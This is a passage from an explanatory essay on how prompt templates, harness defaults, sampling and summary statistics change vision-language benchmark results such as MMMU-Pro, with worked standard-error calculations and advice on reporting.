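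| MMMU-Pro, step by step | vision-only | with the screenshot | requested, after transcription | "Answer:" and a letter on the last line |
| EvalScope | 4 options by default | before the question | requested | "ANSWER:" and a letter on the last line |
| Qwen3-VL | question as text | after the question | not mentioned | not specified |
| Qwen3-VL | vision-only | after the screenshot | requested | not specified |
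| STEP3-VL-10B | question as text | after the question | allowed | "Final answer:" and a letter |

The wording of the benchmark's own templates comes from the Hugging Face copy of the MMMU-Pro prompt file. EvalScope is a free evaluation harness, and Qwen3-VL and STEP3-VL-10B are open models.

EvalScope's default setting probably matters more than its prompt wording. Its documentation for MMMU-Pro, the benchmark by Yue and colleagues, lists the 4-option format as the default. Users have to select the 10-option or vision-only format themselves, and only those two count towards the official score. A model that knows the answers to half of the items and guesses the rest would be expected to score 62.5% with four options and 55% with ten. A user who leaves the default unchanged could therefore report an MMMU-Pro score that is 7.5 points too high from guessing alone.

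The template can also change between versions of a harness, so the harness's name alone doesn't identify the exact prompt. An earlier version, in EvalScope's *VLM Benchmarks*, used "$LETTER" as the answer placeholder, while the later one uses "[LETTER]". This should make no difference for most models, but some small open models that Ismithdeen and colleagues tested copied "$LETTER" into their replies instead of an answer.

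The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses a much shorter template for the vision-only items. The template begins "Identify the problem and solve it" and includes an instruction to think step by step, but none to transcribe the question or finish with a letter. Removing the transcription probably matters little, since its effect was small when Yue and colleagues tested it. Leaving the answer format open could matter more, because it makes answers harder to extract.

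For items with the question as text, the report's template only tells the model to select the correct answer, so an ordinary model may reason or just reply with a letter. The benchmark's own template tells the model to reason step by step. The report does not compare the two templates, so the effect on Qwen3-VL is unknown. GPT-4o gained 13 points on the 4-option items when it was asked to put its answer on the last line instead of replying with only a letter, which suggests that the effect could be large for a model that stops reasoning when the prompt discourages it. The effect is probably much smaller for a model with a reasoning mode.

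### What developers print beside their scores

The reports on Qwen3-VL and STEP3-VL-10B each include an appendix of evaluation prompts. This is more detail than usual, since Reuel and colleagues rarely found even the basic sampling settings in developers' reports. Readers can compare the appendices to see how often the two developers use different prompts for the same benchmark.

On MathVerse, for example, Qwen3-VL received only the image and the question. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) used the vision-only part of that benchmark with the prompt "Answer the question in the image" and an instruction to box the answer. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, Qwen3-VL was told to give the correct answer, while STEP3-VL-10B was told to give the option letter "directly". Comparing the two models' published scores on either benchmark therefore partly means comparing these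 prompts.

Even a single developer may use different prompts for different models. For four video benchmarks, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists a prompt for letter-only answers for the ordinary models and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning for the thinking versions. This is sensible if the aim is to use each model as intended, but the difference between their scores then reflects the prompt as well as the training.

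The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* also gives two scores for the same model on most benchmarks. In the standard mode, the model answers once. In PaCoRe mode, it first produces several answers in parallel, then receives a second prompt containing the question, these answers as "reference responses", and an instruction to write its own solution. PaCoRe raised accuracy on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, from 70.81% to 75.95%, but lowered it on M3GIA, another benchmark, from 78.33% to 73.50%. A table that mixed PaCoRe scores with ordinary single-answer scores would compare results obtained with different amounts of computation.

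The report also states how many runs were averaged for each text-only benchmark, from one to 64. It gives no run counts for the benchmarks with images, so readers can't judge the role of chance in the MathVision and MMMU-Pro scores as they can for the text-only mathematics contests.

Developers' prompts sometimes differ in more than wording. For V-star, a test of finding details in images, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists a prompt that offers the model a tool for zooming in on parts of the image and tells it to keep looking until it can answer. STEP3-VL-10B's prompt for the same test contains only the question and an instruction about the form of the answer. A score with the zoom tool measures the model and the tool together, so it should not be compared with a score without the tool.

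Independent researchers often use different prompts from the developers. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of whether larger vision-language models can do worse than smaller ones, tells models on MMMU to give only the letter and adds "Do not explain" to separate the model's capacity from the help it gets from written reasoning. This is reasonable for comparing models within the study, but its MMMU scores should not be compared with those in the Qwen3-VL report, where the prompt lets the model reason first. The study also varies its prompts between benchmarks. It keeps the hints and format instructions that come with MathVista questions, and on MMBench it adds a description of the image's context where one is available.

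The French company Mistral tried a different way to make scores comparable. For *Pixtral 12B* (2024), it chose prompts that reproduced the published scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This guards against understating rivals' scores with an unsuitable prompt. But matching a total score doesn't prove that the test conditions were the same, because two differences can cancel out. A prompt that suits those two models may also lower a third model's score, and the paper's appendix has a separate section on prompts for Llama models.

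For MMMU and MathVista, Mistral chose a prompt that tells the model to describe the image in detail, then present its reasoning, then answer. It also forbids the model to call a question unanswerable, whereas Polverini and Gregorcic let the model do so with the letter N. A model that gets a faulty item or misreads a figure has to guess under Mistral's prompt but can decline under theirs.

### What must match

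To measure the effect of a prompt, a tester has to keep everything except the prompt the same. To compare two models, everything except the model has to match. The parts to check are:

- Model: the exact version, the company serving it, and whether it runs through a programming interface or a chat product with hidden instructions.
- Items: the same edition, language and subset of the benchmark, with the same number of options.
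- Images: the same resolution and cropping, and the same number of questions per image.
- Prompt: the full text, including the system message, solved examples, hints and the order of image and question. A harness's name is enough only with its version and settings.
- Permission to reason: whether the prompt forbids written reasoning, requests it or leaves the choice to the model.
- Permission to decline: whether the model may reject all the options, and how the scoring treats such a reply.
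- Settings: temperature, reasoning mode and effort, and the maximum length of the reply.
- Support: tools, memory between steps, and the number of answers the model can produce before the final one.
- Answer extraction: whether the score depends on the letter or the meaning, what happens to unreadable replies, and which corrections people made by hand.
- Calculation: what counts as one correct item, which parts of the benchmark enter the average, and whether the score is a mean over runs or the best of several.
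- Uncertainty: the number of runs and the standard error. These need not be equal, but without them it is impossible to tell a small difference from chance.

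## How to measure and report accuracy across prompts

Even when two models receive the same prompt, changing that prompt can reverse their ranking. In *Promptception*, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o by 58.3% to 53.5% on MMMU-Pro's 4-option questions with the baseline prompt, but GPT-4o led by 57.8% to 57.0% on the trimmed mean over the study's 59 image prompts. Testers therefore have to decide which of these accuracies matters before they rank the two models.

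### Where the ranking changes

The individual results from Ismithdeen and colleagues link the reversal to how the prompt asks for the answer. Fourteen prompts keep the baseline's instruction to answer "directly" with the option letter, sometimes misspelt or moved, and Gemini scored higher than GPT-4o with all of them. Another 36 prompts ask these two models for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and GPT-4o scored higher with all of those.

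| Prompts (accuracy on 4-option MMMU-Pro, %) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| Baseline and ten rewordings, mean | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| Four step-by-step prompts, mean | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| All 59 prompts, trimmed mean | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| Best prompt for each model | 68.0 | 65.9 |
| Worst prompt for each model | 39.6 | 18.3 |

Gemini led with the baseline prompt and with all ten rewordings of it. Removing the instruction to answer directly changed the ranking, because it helped GPT-4o more than Gemini.

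The trimmed mean therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts in the pool. Gemini led by an average of 3.4 points with the "directly" prompts, and GPT-4o led by 2.9 points with the "Answer:" prompts, not counting the careless-student role. With equal numbers of each, Gemini would have led by about 0.2 points, which is effectively a tie. GPT-4o came out slightly ahead because the pool contained more than twice as many "Answer:" prompts as "directly" prompts.

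### What a shared prompt removes

A simple model helps to separate the effects. The accuracy of model m with prompt p is:

A_mp = μ_m + β_p + γ_mp + ε_mp

μ_m is the model's mean accuracy over all the prompts of interest. β_p is the prompt effect, the amount by which prompt p raises or lowers accuracy for every model. γ_mp is the model-by-prompt interaction, the additional amount by which this prompt helps or hurts this particular model. ε_mp is noise from the choice of items.

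For example, GPT-4o gained 13.0 points and Gemini gained 7.6 when Ismithdeen and colleagues replaced the baseline with their first step-by-step prompt. The average gain of 10.3 points is the change in the prompt effect. The interaction between model and prompt adds 2.7 points to this average for GPT-4o and subtracts 2.7 for Gemini.

If both models receive prompt p, the difference between their scores is:

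A_1p − A_2p = (μ₁ − μ₂) + (γ_1p − γ_2p) + (ε_1p − ε_2p)

When two models get the same prompt, the prompt effect β_p is the same in both scores, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The interaction between model and prompt remains because it differs between the models, but averaging over more prompts makes it smaller. If the models get different prompts, as they often do in published comparisons, the prompt effects don't cancel either.

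*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks that use language models as judges. A judge's harshness affects the comparison between systems only if it lowers one system's score more than the others'.

### A worked example

Suppose two models each score about 58% on 1,730 items. The standard error from the choice of items is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,730), or 1.2 points, for each model. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is 1.2 × √2, or 1.7 points.

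With V prompts, N items, accuracy a and an interaction with standard deviation σ for each model, the standard error of the difference becomes:

SE = √( 2 × ( σ² / V + a × (1 − a) / N ) )

If σ is 2 points, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × (4 + 1.41)), or about 3.3 points, with one prompt and √(2 × (0.4 + 1.41)), or about 1.9 points, with ten. A difference must exceed about twice its standard error to be significant at the 95% level, which means 6.4 points with one prompt and 3.7 with ten. Gemini's lead of 4.8 points with one randomly chosen prompt would not establish that it was better over the whole pool.

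The 2-point figure is an assumption, but a realistic one for a varied pool of prompts. Across all prompts except the careless-student role and three that present the question as a contest, the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, or 2.3 points per model if both contributed equally. Across the baseline and its ten rewordings, the standard deviation was about 1.2 points per model, so a tester who varies only the wording needs fewer prompts.

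Pairing the items reduces the error further. Both models answer the same questions, and they tend to find the same ones hard, so part of the item noise cancels. If b is the number of items that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the item error of the difference between two nearly equal models is about:

SE_items = √(b + c) / N

If two models each score 58% and their results are independent, they would differ on about 843 of the 1,730 items, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 1.7 points. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, they would differ on about 421 items, and the standard error would be 1.2 points. Calculating the standard error requires each model's result on every item, so two published averages are not enough.

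| Design | Replies per model | SE, independent items (points) | SE, paired items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1,730 items | 1,730 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 prompt, 3,460 items | 3,460 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 prompts, 1,730 items each | 3,460 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 prompts, 1,730 items each | 17,300 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 prompts, 173 different items each | 1,730 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With one prompt, pairing barely helps because most of the error comes from the interaction. Doubling the number of items helps little for the same reason, so the same money is better spent on running a second prompt on the original items.

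The last design needs no more queries than a single-prompt run. The tester divides the items at random among ten prompts and uses the same division for both models. In this simple statistical model, it estimates the average difference as precisely as the design that needs ten times as many queries. In practice the larger design does somewhat better, because asking each item in ten ways also averages out changes on that item. The larger design also gives a usable score for each prompt, while in the smaller one each prompt's score is based on only 173 items and has a standard error of almost four points.

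Which error to report also depends on what the score is meant to represent. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, a 2026 NIST publication distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns a broader population of similar questions. If only these 1,730 items matter, the error from sampling items disappears, but the interaction still contributes 2.8 points with one prompt and 0.9 with ten.

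### How much prompts matter compared with items

How best to divide the effort depends on where the variation comes from. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recommends finding out with a small pilot. The tester runs a few items with several prompts, models and settings, fits a statistical model to the results, and calculates which addition would reduce the error most.

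On the text-only benchmark MMLU, Messing found that questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy and the prompt terms for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. The best plan was to add questions first, then add prompts once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times with one prompt was a poor use of the budget, with errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as under the best plan.

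Repeated runs are still needed to separate the effect of a prompt from random variation in the replies, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs. A few repeats on a sample of the items may be enough.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reached a more worrying conclusion about prompts. They made changes that preserved the meaning of text-only questions, such as typos, extra spaces, stray characters and paraphrases. A single such change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. They divided the variance of the marks, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, into two parts:

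Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between items in the share of prompt versions that the model gets right. V_prompt is the variance in correctness across prompt versions of the same item, averaged over items. Suppose a model gets half of the items right with every version, a quarter wrong with every version, and the remaining quarter right with half of the versions. Its accuracy is 62.5% and the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the last quarter of items varies with the prompt, and each of those items has a variance of 0.25, so V_prompt is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or 27% of the total. This can happen even if accuracy is 62.5% with every version, because the items that become wrong when the prompt changes can be balanced by others that become right.

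For some models, the share reached half. This is consistent with Messing's 2.7%, because Romanou and colleagues measured variation in single marks, while Messing measured variation in the final average. The changes to the prompts also differed in severity. Averaged over six benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change, such as a typo, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points, while the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 points.

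GPT-5 lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively, so recent models are also affected. However, it ran with minimal reasoning and might have been steadier with more. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so the share they attribute to prompts includes some random variation and is an upper limit.

### Which summary to report

Once a tester has scores for several prompts, the choice of summary can matter as much as the choice of prompts.

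| Summary | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | How accurate is the model with a random prompt from this pool? | a few strange prompts can shift it |
| Trimmed mean | How accurate is it with an ordinary prompt from this pool? | discards the best prompts even if their gains are real |
| Worst case | How low can accuracy fall? | one unsuitable prompt can decide the result |
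| Best case | How high can accuracy go with a well-chosen prompt? | rises with the number of prompts tried |
| Spread | How much does the choice of prompt matter? | gives no information about the level of accuracy |

Worst-case accuracy comes from a single prompt, so it is only as informative as that prompt. GPT-4o leads Gemini by 21 points on this measure only because Gemini followed the careless-student role more fully. Without the role-play and contest prompts, both models did worst when told to focus strictly on the image, and Gemini led by 52.7% to 51.5%. The careless-student prompt also adds about a third of a point to GPT-4o's lead in a plain mean. Trimming the mean removes that effect, but it also removes the gains from reasoning.

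The best score among several prompts overestimates the typical accuracy across prompts, and the gap grows with the number of prompts tried. If prompt scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten prompts will score about 3 points above the mean on average, and the best of 100 about 5 points above. Part of that gain may be luck with the particular test items. A tester can exclude that luck by choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting its accuracy on another.

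It makes sense to report both the range and the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, along with the number of prompts. The range from the lowest to the highest score usually widens as the tester adds prompts, so ranges based on different numbers of prompts are not comparable. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, but it can hide a single prompt with very low accuracy.

All five measures require the same number of replies if the tester runs every prompt on every item. For the 59 prompts and 1,730 items, each model must produce 102,070 replies. The best case requires more replies if it needs a separate set of items for choosing the prompt.

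### Estimating many prompts from a few replies

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that needs only a small part of the full table. It borrows a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on a person's ability and a question's difficulty. PromptEval replaces the person's ability with the quality of the prompt.

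The method has four steps:

1. Choose a small number of prompt-item pairs, so that each prompt and each item appears about equally often, and run only those.
2. Estimate a quality tᵢ for each prompt and a difficulty dⱼ for each item.
3. Use these estimates to predict the marks for the pairs that the model never answered.
4. Combine the observed and predicted marks into an accuracy for each prompt, then sort the accuracies from lowest to highest.

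In the simplest version, the predicted chance of a right answer is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(tᵢ − dⱼ)))

A prompt with quality 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item with difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item with difficulty 2. More elaborate versions also use a prompt's text to estimate its quality, so results for one prompt improve the estimates for similar prompts.

On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompts with about as many replies as two single-prompt evaluations. They needed fewer replies to estimate the median than to estimate scores near the top or bottom of the distribution. On MMMU-Pro, two single-prompt evaluations would take 3,460 replies, about 3% of the number needed to run 59 prompts on every question.

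They suggest using the median of this distribution to represent typical performance, the 95% quantile (the score that only about one prompt in 20 exceeds) to represent what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile to represent the experience of someone with no such skill. These quantiles are safer than the single best and worst scores because one odd prompt affects them less.

An important weakness of the simplest version is that it assumes a prompt with higher quality is better on every item. Step-by-step prompting raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy in business and lowered it in art, which the formula can't represent with one quality per prompt. Fitting each subject separately would help, and Maia Polo and colleagues analysed MMLU by subject. But they tested PromptEval only on text, so a tester working with images should first check its predictions on a sample of complete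 results.

In their MMLU data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first among 15 open models with every one of the 100 prompts. Averages over the whole test changed fairly little between prompts, but within single subjects the gap between a model's best and worst prompt was typically around 10 points. No prompts worked consistently well across models. In the simple model's terms, the interaction was large enough to matter within subjects but too small to displace a clear leader on the whole test.

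### Averaging 15 prompts in image safety classification

Researchers can also average across prompts by combining the model's outputs for each item before scoring them. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested this on seven open vision-language models in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. Each model had to label an input as safe or unsafe, and the researchers recorded the probability of "unsafe" as its first token. They used 15 prompts that kept the task and labels the same but varied the wording and whether the model could add an explanation.

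The probabilities for the same input varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation that averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The models were more often wrong on the inputs whose probabilities varied most.

Weng and colleagues then took the mean of the 15 probabilities for each input. They measured its quality with the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors heavily:

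NLL = −(1/N) × Σ [ yᵢ × ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) × ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

pᵢ is the predicted probability that input i is unsafe, and yᵢ is 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Giving an unsafe input a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, while giving it 0.5 costs only 0.7. If one prompt gives 0.01 and another 0.99, their mean of 0.5 avoids the large penalty. Averaging is therefore certain to do at least as well as the average single prompt on this measure.

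The mean beat even the best single prompt on 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Three prompts typically gave 60% of the improvement from all 15, five gave 76% and seven gave 83%.

The results were much weaker on the second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with text queries. Weng and colleagues compared the mean with a constant guess of 0.403, the share of unsafe examples in the training set of the first benchmark, UnsafeBench. The mean beat this guess for six of the seven models on UnsafeBench's test images, but for only two on HoliSafe-Bench.

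Alarm thresholds did not transfer well between datasets. Weng and colleagues set each threshold so that 5% of safe training examples would trigger a false alarm. With the mean score, the actual rate was 6.0% on UnsafeBench's test images and 17.4% on HoliSafe-Bench. Averaging made the probabilities less dependent on wording but did not correct for the change in data.

With labelled examples, a single prompt became competitive with the mean across prompts. Weng and colleagues used the examples to choose a prompt and adjust its probabilities. On UnsafeBench, its average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.546, against 0.566 for a similarly adjusted mean. On HoliSafe-Bench, the adjusted mean did better, at 0.651 against 0.680.

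These results concern the quality of probabilities and don't show that averaging raises accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Also, if a benchmark combines 15 outputs per item while users ask once, its score will describe a system that uses more computation than theirs. Averaging 15 separate accuracies avoids this problem because it estimates the accuracy of one ordinary query.

### One minimal prompt or the best prompt for each model

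Researchers disagree about whether every model should receive the same plain prompt or the prompt that suits it best. Polverini and Gregorcic used the same plain prompt for every model in their physics tests. They argue that prompt writing is still largely trial and error and hard to standardise, so tailored prompts would add differences unrelated to the models. A minimal prompt also resembles ordinary use, and current models often reason step by step without being told to.

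They acknowledge that their prompt "likely underestimates the full potential of certain models", especially those that respond well to step-by-step instructions or subject-specific guidance. The size of the underestimate is likely to vary from model to model, which could change their ranking.

Tan and colleagues made a similar trade-off in LEVANTE-bench. No single prompt suited both their larger and smaller models, but they used one minimal default prompt in the main experiments to keep the comparison fair.

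The case for tailored prompts is strongest when an evaluation is meant to find the limit of what a model can do. A safety evaluator checking for a dangerous ability can't assume that users will stick to a plain prompt. A company that plans to employ skilled prompt writers will learn little from a score obtained with a poor prompt. Such evaluations need elicitation, which means refining prompts and settings to get a model's best performance.

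Solving a problem with any fair prompt shows that a model is able to solve it, but if the model fails with one prompt, another might still work. Suppose a rule applied to any model that could reach 60% on MMMU-Pro's 4-option questions. GPT-4o would appear to fall below that threshold with the baseline prompt, although it can reach it with a step-by-step prompt.

However, best-prompt scores are easier to manipulate. A developer who tries 100 prompts on its own model and one on a rival's will probably exaggerate its lead. Ismithdeen and colleagues complain that developers often report best-case results from carefully selected prompts. A fair comparison requires giving every model the same number of candidate prompts, the same items for choosing between them and a similar budget. Even then, the tester can't rule out a better prompt.

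Using the same prompt for every model can still favour one of them, as the shared baseline prompt in *Promptception* favoured Gemini over GPT-4o. A prompt that neither requests nor forbids reasoning is a better default than one that tells the model to answer "directly".

A few minimal prompts with different wordings are best for comparing everyday performance. They keep the advantages Polverini and Gregorcic describe and reduce the risk that one wording happens to suit one model. To support a claim about the limits of a model's ability, testers should search for a strong prompt for each model and report how they searched. Publishing both scores is useful because the gap between them shows how much users could gain from better prompts.

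### Current guidance on reporting

NIST's draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, was open for comment until the end of March 2026. Its practices are meant to be voluntary. Researchers at Princeton University responded with results from 14 recent models and more than 500 benchmark runs. They urged NIST to make reliability a main objective of evaluation because they consider accuracy "necessary but insufficient".

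The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) excludes designing new evaluations and interpreting results, so evaluators must look elsewhere for advice on whether a difference between two models is meaningful.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Like Messing, they recommend an explicit statistical model that divides the variation in scores among its sources. This approach can also estimate each item's difficulty, which helps evaluators find faulty questions.

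NIST has also started a voluntary testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation, whose first tasks use vision-language models to analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to Defense One (2026), it will provide unseen test data with common metrics and scoring. That would fix the items and the scoring rule for all participants, but scores would still depend on the prompts unless the programme fixed those too or asked participants to publish them.

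Messing adds that testers should average only prompts that share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Direct-answer and step-by-step prompts call for different levels of reasoning, so their results belong in separate rows. The trimmed mean in *Promptception* combines them, which hides the pattern behind the change in ranking.

Besides the details needed to match two studies, a report on accuracy across prompts should contain:

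- The purpose of the score: typical accuracy, the worst likely result or the best achievable one, and whether it applies only to these items or to similar ones as well.
- How the tester chose the pool of prompts, and whether that choice came before the results.
- The accuracy for each prompt as well as the summary, with separate groups for prompts that forbid reasoning, leave it open or request it.
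- The standard error of each important difference, with a statement of whether it covers items, prompts and repeated runs.
- The share of unreadable replies for each prompt.
- For a best-prompt score, the number of prompts tried for each model and the items used to choose between them.
- The mark for every item, model and prompt, so that others can pair the items or calculate a different summary.

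For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, this would mean reporting two results instead of one ranking. Gemini led by 3.6 points on the baseline prompt and its ten rewordings, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points if the items are treated as independent. GPT-4o led by 1.3 points on the four step-by-step prompts, with a margin of about 3.3. Gemini was therefore probably better when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but the data don't show which model was better when it asked for reasoning.
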